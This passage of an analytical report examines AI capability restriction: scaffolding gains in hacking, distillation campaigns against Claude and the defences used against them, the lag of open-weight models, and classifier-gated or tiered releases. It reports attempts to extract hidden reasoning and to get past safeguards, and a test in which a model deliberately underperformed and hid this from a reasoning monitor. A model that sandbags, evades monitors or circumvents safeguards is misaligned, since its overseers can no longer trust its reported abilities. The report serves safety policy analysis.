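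Results from real projects are mixed. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program, but 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox fixed in April 2026 were credited to it. In a reply to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort objects that the experiments with tiny models are weak evidence about AISLE's full system, which Fort says has matched and sometimes surpassed Mythos. That may be so, but the two systems' records cover different code, dates and budgets.

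The study by Galea Curmi and Wilde is better designed for comparing harnesses, although it leaves out Mythos. All the models searched the same program for unpublished flaws, so they could not have memorised the answers. Four of them each worked with a minimal prompt, with detailed instructions, and with those instructions plus a map of how the program's parts connect. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

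| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

With detailed instructions, the cheaper Composer-2.5 overtook GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.1 came fairly close to what GPT-5.5 found with a minimal prompt. GLM-5.1 also produced more false reports, at 28% compared with 10%. Gemma nearly doubled its total and was still far behind. A harness can evidently make up for a moderate difference between models, but not for a large one. (The map helped only Gemma once the instructions were in place, so more scaffolding isn't always better.)

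A good harness also doesn't remove the differences between models. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two Anthropic models in the same security reviewer. Opus 5 found 14 flaws that Sonnet 5 missed, and missed 2 that Sonnet 5 found.

The evidence therefore supports the claim about refined harnesses reasonably well for finding common types of flaw, but poorly for building attacks. Settling the remaining questions would require testing a restricted model and several public ones on the same unpublished flaws, with equal budgets and a harness tuned to each model, which none of these studies did.

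### Missing knowledge and missing skill

Retrieval is good at supplying facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer biology questions once the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Using the facts over a long task is harder. AISI's trends report describes models that could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering), even when the instructions did not name them. The same models struggled to complete the design and made errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order.

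Long tasks are difficult partly because errors accumulate. If a task has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete all of them in 0.95³² ≈ 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, the figure is 72%. A search engine does little to make each step more reliable unless the errors come from missing facts.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows the same pattern in hacking. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short, narrow tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The comparison also rests on only a few simulated networks.

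Scaffolding can supply some skill too. Lbath and colleagues gave models better working habits, such as testing a repair before declaring it finished, without teaching them anything new about the flaws. Scaffolding most easily adds habits that can be written as rules, and judgement about which repair to try is harder to write down. That may be why the small Gemma model, even in its own harness, repaired only about half as many flaws as the larger one.

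Hardly any of these experiments tested a deliberately weakened variant in the subject it was missing. Most of the weaker models were small or old, which makes them worse at almost everything, including following plans and using tools. A variant made by filtering out a subject keeps those general abilities, so it may gain more from a good harness than a small model with the same score. A variant that lacked the skill for long tasks would gain less, but it would also be much less useful to ordinary users.

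### Why changing the weights can't rule this out

A model's weights determine how it responds to a given input, but not what someone puts in that input or what a program does with the output. A weakened model that is still worth using has to read unfamiliar documents, follow instructions and operate tools, and scaffolding relies on these same abilities.

Unlearning methods such as circuit breaking can make retrieval less useful, but a program can still send the forbidden part of the task to other software or another model. In the extreme case, that software or model does all the dangerous work and the weakened model contributes nothing important. The developer can reduce its own model's contribution but can't control the rest of the system.

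A test result before release therefore describes a model together with one harness. The smaller Gemma model repaired 4.8% of the flaws in one setup and 40.8% in another, with the same weights. Developers can test a weakened variant in the best harness they can build, but people will keep building better ones after its release. METR (2024) suggested adding a safety margin to test results to allow for later improvements by outsiders, and Davidson and colleagues had proposed a similar buffer. It is hard to say how large that margin should be, because gains from harnesses have ranged from nothing to 36 percentage points.

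## Distillation from stronger models and how fast rivals catch up

A stronger model can help a weaker one without changing its weights, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it designed a harness for Gemma. Distillation does change the weights, by training the weaker model on the stronger model's answers. Anyone who can fine-tune a weakened variant and buy answers from a stronger model can use distillation to restore some of the capabilities the developer removed. Rival companies can use the same method to catch up with the full model, and once they have, withholding the full model achieves very little.

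### What a student learns from its teacher

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the student model was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Customers of a commercial API usually get only the finished text. They can still collect a large set of questions, record the API's answers and fine-tune their own model to reproduce them.

The stronger model's answers are valuable because good examples are otherwise scarce. An expert may need hours to write a solution to a hard programming problem, while a strong model can produce thousands in a day. Long answers also teach more than short ones, as Greenblatt and colleagues found when unlocking their password-locked models. Copiers therefore most want the teacher's reasoning, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Without it, the student model has to work out the steps itself.

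A strong model can also grade a weaker model's attempts, providing the feedback that reinforcement learning needs to tell good attempts from bad ones. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude this way. The strong model's solutions can also get reinforcement learning started when the weaker model hardly ever finds a right answer by itself, as with the locked models in mathematics.

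Answers that are useful to customers are usually also useful for training another model, and the seller can rarely tell from a single request which use the customer intends. Blocking dangerous questions helps only partly, because the student model can still gain general ability from answers to the permitted ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues found in January 2026 that harmless-looking answers from a stronger model closed about 40% of a capability gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) similarly claims, based on the company's own research but without giving figures, that distillation can help a model towards dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about them. It adds that the student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards, which is unsurprising where those safeguards are separate classifiers running on the teacher's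 servers.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to large-scale copying since early 2025 and that Google published an account of it in early 2026. Anthropic's disclosures are the most detailed. The company does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories that want Claude's answers have to get them through intermediaries or false accounts.

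In February 2026, Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, which wanted coding and tool use, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, which also wanted data analysis and the ability to operate a computer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

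Anthropic next accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In a June letter to American lawmakers, described in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September its count for Alibaba had grown to 151 million, and it had named seven companies since the February disclosure. The table gives the five for which Anthropic published totals. The daily averages are calculated from those totals, treating "between May and July" as three full months.

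| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What the company sought or used Claude for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning, answers to its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning, answers to its own customers |
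| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning, grading and cleaning of training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Coding sessions, grading |

These totals are a poor guide to how much each company's models gained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already copied. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly resold Claude by passing some of their own customers' requests to it and presenting the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

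DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 in the February disclosure to 12 million in two weeks of July. The increase probably reflects both more copying and better detection by Anthropic.

The other two companies relied on less direct access. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own access service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built the service to harvest the conversations.

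### The replies, and what remains unproven

The accused companies have said little in reply. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that none of the three named in February had responded by publication. Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic named three months later. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

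China's Ministry of Commerce took the same position in September. A spokesperson called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American developers do use it. Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, but it objects to covert copying by companies that its terms exclude.

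The ministry was responding to a joint advisory from American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), on Chinese copying of American models. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it.

Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of the entries, but GPT-5 came out after the period the agencies give. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, among the models that Moonshot supposedly exploited. These problems don't show that the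 campaigns didn't happen, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

The sharpest dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop it, and the agencies later wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to do so. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, quotes a reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xia, who said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days must be a Guinness record. But Fable 5 had already been on sale in June, before the American government restricted it, so Moonshot had five weeks. That is still very short for building a model from nothing, but it is long enough to add some fresh data in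 the last stage of training, and MiniMax had needed only a day to change targets.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers were also sceptical. Several saw no evidence for the distillation claim, and some credited K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's September account doesn't settle the matter either. It describes Moonshot's campaign at length but names only Opus as a target.

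Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, in some cases to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Still, the campaigns probably weren't largely invented, because the accounts are specific and Google and OpenAI have made similar complaints. It is much less certain how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. Anthropic attributes their rapid progress "in significant part" to extraction from American models, but it has published no measurement to support this.

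### Finding and banning the copiers

The most obvious countermeasure is to find and close the accounts used for distillation. Developers look for thousands of similar requests aimed at one narrow ability, accounts that share payment methods, and new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. Anthropic also trains classifiers to detect copying attempts and can demand proof of identity.

Bans have so far pushed the traffic to other accounts. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. One intermediary ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. The bans may still have made copying harder, since we don't know how much more there would have been without them.

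Uren doubts that the US can do much better, because copying is a by-product of a larger trade. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China buy American AI services through intermediaries, sometimes at 70% to 90% below the official price. The intermediaries can charge so little partly because they use free sign-up credits and sell records of customers' conversations to companies that train models. They supply false documents for identity checks, and some recruit people in low-income countries to pass the checks in person.

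Detectors that look for unusual requests have a serious problem, because many of the requests used for distillation come from real people doing real work, and the copying happens later, when someone sells the transcript. SenseTime bought the transcripts it trained on from vendors, so it did not need to send Claude the requests itself.

### Hiding the reasoning and spoiling the answers

Developers can also make each answer less useful for training a student model. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the original text. Users still get the conclusion, but a student model trained on these answers doesn't see many of the steps that led to it.

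Several companies found ways to recover the full reasoning anyway. In one case, a laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different approach. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the few approaches that had worked. Even a defence that stopped 99.9% of 12,000 approaches would let 12 through, and a copier could rely on just one of them until the developer noticed.

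Anthropic also limited how new API accounts can change the earlier parts of a conversation, starting with Fable 5.1. That model came out at the start of September, after all the campaigns in the table, so those campaigns don't show whether the restriction works. Developers can hide a model's reasoning, but when it writes software, they can't hide the code it produces or the commands it runs, because those are the product the customer is paying for.

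The three agencies recommend the more aggressive step of subtly altering answers to suspected copiers so that a student model gains less from them. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards with a similar aim that would not make the service worse for legitimate customers. It has not described any test of how such changes affect a student model. The agencies warn that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such defences and switch automatically to another source when one fails.

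This approach is risky because it can give spoiled answers to honest customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of accounts belong to copiers, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 900 copiers and 990 honest customers, so more than half the people receiving spoiled answers would have done nothing wrong. A developer can correct a mistaken ban when the customer complains, but customers can't easily complain about slightly worse answers because they might never notice them.

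There is better evidence for classifiers that restrict a subject. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on hacking. According to Anthropic, Fable's safety classifiers degraded the results so much that Zhipu gave up. Its employees then turned to another American laboratory's leading model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. They chose these two models expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker than Fable's.

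The classifiers protected Fable, and Zhipu copied answers from other models instead. GLM-5.3 then became the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability. Nobody outside Zhipu knows whether it would have done so without the copied answers, or whether Fable's answers would have made it stronger still. A developer's classifiers can reduce what a rival learns from that developer's model, but the rival can still learn from whichever comparable model has the weakest protection.

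The most complete countermeasure to distillation is not to sell the model to the public. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. This is partly because a company can't send millions of requests to a model it can't access, but it is still the result the developer wants.

### How far behind the open models are

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long a restriction can be useful.

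Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index places models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

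The 93 days include 29 that passed after Moonshot published the weights. On the day of publication, 4 November, the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears, so two people using the same method a month apart can get different answers. It also doesn't predict when open models will match today's best. Fable 5.2 scored 368, and no open model has matched that score yet.

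The method makes open models look slightly better than they are, because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model's score rose from 320 to 340 on 1 September. An open model that scored 321 would count as level with the September model, although it barely beat the previous best.

Other general measures give a similar or slightly longer lag. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its own index, which combines many tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 sets of test questions and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public sets, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to familiar tests, or the questions may end up in the training data, so a lag measured mostly on public tests is likely to be too short.

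The lag in hacking is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that covers only hacking. It again measured the lag by looking backwards, and found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the difference from the three-month estimate reflects a different model and an earlier date as well as a different subject.

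Using its own hacking tests, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag had stayed about the same since then. Kimi, whose weights were published in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which dates from June.

### Why the lag can't show what distillation contributed

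All these calculations use only test scores and release dates, so they can't show whether distillation from Claude helped Kimi, or by how much. Measuring that would take something like the never-taught baseline, a second Kimi trained in the same way but without Claude's answers. Moonshot could in principle build one, but it has no reason to publish the result.

Nobody has accused Amazon of copying, and its model, Ergo, trails Kimi by about three months. But copying may not explain that gap, because the two companies also differ in their staff, methods, budgets and release dates, any of which could account for it.

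Raschka's older figures are a better reason for caution. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, before the campaigns that the American agencies describe. An open model can evidently get that close without large-scale covert copying. Kimi's lag on release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro while Anthropic was tightening its defences. This is only weak evidence that the defences failed, because Moonshot could have collected its data earlier and the lag depends on when closed laboratories release their models.

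The Mythos 5 comparison is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic did not detect anyone distilling that model, yet roughly five months later an open model from Moonshot did about as well on AISI's three networks. Moonshot may have achieved this through its own research, and it may also have learned from Claude models on public sale, including Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

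## What released variants have shown

Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly released models that are deliberately less useful for hacking than the best ones they have built. Because these are full-sized commercial models, they can provide evidence that experiments on small models can't. But the releases were products and weren't designed as experiments, so most of the results have more than one plausible explanation.

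Anthropic tried to limit the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.7 during training, and it trained Claude Opus 5 without deliberately including security tasks. Claude Fable 5 has the full hacking ability, but when a request would use that ability, safety classifiers send the request to a weaker model.

### Training a skill down

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, a week after limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In the announcement, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them while leaving other abilities alone. It didn't describe these efforts or say how well they worked.

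The clearest published figures come from CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model reproduces known flaws in real open-source software. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to jcmunera, a personal blog. A digest of the Mythos Preview system card, hugobowne's *Section 3*, gives 67% for Opus 4.6. On those numbers, Opus 4.7 scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and 10 points lower than Mythos Preview.

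The 6-point gain may not be real, because the scores come from different documents and Anthropic may have changed the test setup in between. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the model's system card as showing hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Other skills improved a lot. The Decoder reports that the model's score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%.

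A successful reduction would keep hacking skill roughly level while other skills rose, but so might new training that concentrated on office work. The 10-point gap with Mythos Preview is even weaker evidence about the reduction, since Mythos Preview is the stronger model in general. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes a chart that shows Opus 4.7 behind Mythos Preview on ordinary benchmarks too.

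To measure the effect of its efforts to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability, Anthropic would need to compare the model with a version trained the same way but without those efforts. The announcement doesn't report such a comparison.

### Leaving security tasks out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which came out on 24 July, states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic attributes any hacking skill the model has to general improvement, and gave the same explanation for the smaller Sonnet 5.

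The results differ between finding flaws and exploiting them, which means turning them into working attacks. Epoch AI warns against confusing these two skills.

Anthropic measured these skills with its safeguards switched off. In its own OSS-Fuzz test, a model gets a starting point in one of 228 open-source projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be, and scores points for anything from a crash to full control of the program. In the Firefox test, it gets a set of known crashes and has to build an exploit from one of them. In ExploitBench, it has to write exploits for 41 known browser flaws. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, simulates attacks with many dependent stages.

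The last column of the table, calculated from Anthropic's scores, gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 (released in May) and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

| Test | What counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets fully taken over | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox | Trials with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
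| ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench | Challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at making programs crash but was clearly behind on every harder task. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them.

The evidence about finding flaws is thinner than that conclusion suggests, because only the first row of the table measures how well the models find them. Anthropic also cites the Firefox test, where Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. In that test, Anthropic gave the models crashes that Opus 4.6 had already discovered, so they did not have to find any themselves. Partial credit was for an early stage of exploitation.

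AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, poorly secured company networks from the inside. Opus 5 completed one network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-protected network that no model has finished, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than the Mythos models. On the third, an industrial control system, it did worse than Mythos Preview, the only model to have completed that network.

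These results are consistent with the weakness at exploitation because AISI builds the networks around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who finds a reused password can log in, which takes much less specialist skill than turning a browser crash into control of the machine.

### Did coding skill bring hacking skill with it?

Opus 5 probably gained some of its skill at exploiting software from general training. It produced 99 complete exploits in ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8, which was released only 57 days earlier. Anthropic hadn't set out to teach the model this skill. The improvement makes sense for finding flaws, because training a model to debug software also teaches it to notice the bugs that matter for security.

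Building exploits has less in common with ordinary programming, and Opus 5 stayed behind in that area although it was about as good as Fable 5 in general. Anthropic said that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on eight of 13 benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026). Willison's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) noted that it was leading the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5. In the Firefox test, however, Opus 5 produced complete exploits in 52% of trials, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. This gap suggests that general ability does not fully determine hacking ability.

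The missing security training is only one possible explanation for the difference. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5 and may well be a smaller model. It may also be worse at very long tasks. Mowshowitz observed in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitGym, a set of 869 real flaws to exploit, it came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when both had six.

It is also unclear how much security training Opus 5 missed. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train the model on security tasks, which is a weaker claim than saying it removed security material from the data. The training data included text from the public internet, which contains a lot about hacking, and text generated by other models. If a strong hacking model wrote some of the generated text, Opus 5 could have picked up related skills through distillation, even from harmless examples. Nothing in the system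 card shows that this happened.

The spillover was large, but it is hard to say how much came from coding skill alone. Leaving the subject out of training did not weaken Opus 5 enough to do without safety classifiers. Anthropic considered it close enough to Mythos 5 to need classifiers like those on Fable 5.

The gap has since grown again because Anthropic improved the full model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests, including OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic has also replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, so the July figures no longer describe what it sells.

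### One set of weights, two products

Fable 5 went on sale in June alongside Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the system told the user about the switch.

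This is the only release with a proper comparison model, Mythos 5. On most subjects, the public got the same ability as Mythos 5. On restricted subjects, it got Opus 4.8, which has its own cyber safeguards and built a complete exploit in 8.8% of the Firefox trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. This reduction is larger than any achieved by changing what Anthropic's models learned.

Fable's classifiers are a more fragile safeguard than weakening the model itself, because someone who gets past them has the full ability at once, without any training. But Anthropic can repair a classifier and apply the repair to every user.

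Anthropic tested the classifiers extensively before release. When nobody tried to evade them, they kept Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. An outside bug bounty programme, which pays people to find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak (a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request) in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. It therefore keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, which helps it recognise attacks spread over many requests.

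More than 1,000 hours is a lot of testing before release, but once a model is on sale, a thousand people can spend as many hours on it in an afternoon. The American government restricted both models in June and Anthropic suspended access to them, so their first period on the market was also short. In the July system card, the company wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 or Opus 5. Such a jailbreak would be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks on a highly capable model. One outside firm spent about 100 hours testing the safeguards of Opus 5 and completed one of the test tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Two other firms completed none.

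### What the classifiers cost

Fable's classifiers triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes everyone who uses the model to write emails. Biologists triggered the switch far more often, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months.

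In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that the biology classifier learns from and retrained it. In its tests, this cut biology-related switches by about 85%, which implies that about that share had been unnecessary by its revised standard. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

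The model that answers blocked questions also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which is considerably stronger. A user whose biology question triggered the classifier in August therefore got a better answer than in June, although the withheld model was the same. The strength of the restricted service depends on the fallback model as well as the classifier, and the fallback will keep improving.

Anthropic has also changed which hacking tasks its models block. Opus 5 lets anyone search source code for flaws, and Fable 5.1 has done the same since September. Both still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software is distributed. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source code are mostly defending it, whereas attackers more often have only the compiled program. But attackers can also read open-source code, so the distinction protects open-source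 software less well. Mowshowitz remarked that it favours those who share only compiled programs.

The change makes sense because Opus 5 was already about as good as Mythos 5 at getting programs to crash. Blocking source-code searches on Fable alone would have withheld a skill that anyone could already get from the cheaper model. But the change also meant that between June and September the public gained access to part of what Anthropic had been withholding, without anyone having to break a safeguard.

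Verified users can get access to more capabilities. Security professionals can apply to have blocks lifted for research on flaws, and companies can apply for permission to test network defences. In June, Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would remove Fable's biology and chemistry safeguards but keep its cyber ones. Lifting safeguards selectively gives a developer much the same choice of combinations as switchable modules would, without separating the subjects inside the model.

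### Levels of access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. It took 29 hours to break out of a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official version. OpenAI's experts supervised the work but contributed no ideas.

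OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The public doesn't get all of this. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company describes several levels of access to the same model:

- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a version that refuses a broader range of security requests.
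- Ordinary users get the default version, which also refuses harmful requests and has classifiers watching it.
- A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work from the start.
- Defenders admitted to a programme called Daybreak Blue were to follow.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI relies partly on the model itself to enforce these levels. It trained Astra with an adjustable boundary for refusals, so the company can make the same weights more cautious for some accounts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures don't include the effect of the classifiers. Refusals of this kind are easy to remove by fine-tuning, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss, but only for someone who has the weights.

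OpenAI has not published enough to show how much weaker the default version is. Its exploit results are for the full model and "reflect capabilities with Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration". There are no matching scores for the default version, which most customers use. The refusal rate can't replace those scores because it measures how often the model declines, not how far a determined user would get with its answers.

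OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI expected the limits to interfere with such work more at launch than it ultimately wants, and planned to ease them later, much as Anthropic did with biology.

### Tests that the developer chooses

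Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies that sell the models. Those companies chose the tests and often replace them. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from the Opus 5 system card because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. That is a good reason, but CyberGym was also the main published test for comparing Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Nobody can extend that comparison to Opus 5 to see whether April's efforts to reduce hacking skill had a lasting effect.

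Old tests can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one. Anthropic's ExploitGym results have a different problem, because each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. Neither problem invalidates the general ranking, which AISI's and Irregular's tests broadly support, but small differences between models' scores are weak evidence of a difference in ability.

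A low score needs even more careful interpretation, because the model may have refused to answer some questions. On OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge test in biology, Astra got 63% of the questions right. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. If Astra had answered every question, its score would have been between the two.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could do badly on purpose. When researchers told it to underperform on the WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor had detected nearly all of those given by GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no sign that Astra underperforms deliberately without being told to, but a developer who wants to show that a model is weak has to rule this out. OpenAI concluded that it probably could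 not detect such behaviour reliably.

### Weights that outsiders cannot train

Neither company has published the weights of these models, so no outside researcher can run the kind of relearning experiment that exposed the weaknesses of RMU and TAR. AISI and the other testers can send requests, build tools around a model and look for ways past its safeguards, but they can't fine-tune Opus 4.7 on hacking tasks to find out whether Anthropic removed the skill or only hid it.

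A useful test would measure how much training on exploits Opus 5 would need to match Mythos 5. It probably wouldn't need much, because it can already find flaws and sometimes exploits them, so reinforcement learning would have successes to reward from the start. Anthropic could run this test itself and publish the result, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

A customer can't exploit that kind of weakness as long as the weights stay on the companies' servers. If the weights were stolen, the thief would still need to do some training to undo the weakening in Opus 5, but none for Fable 5, because its weights are the same as Mythos 5's.

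## What this means for export controls and tiered access

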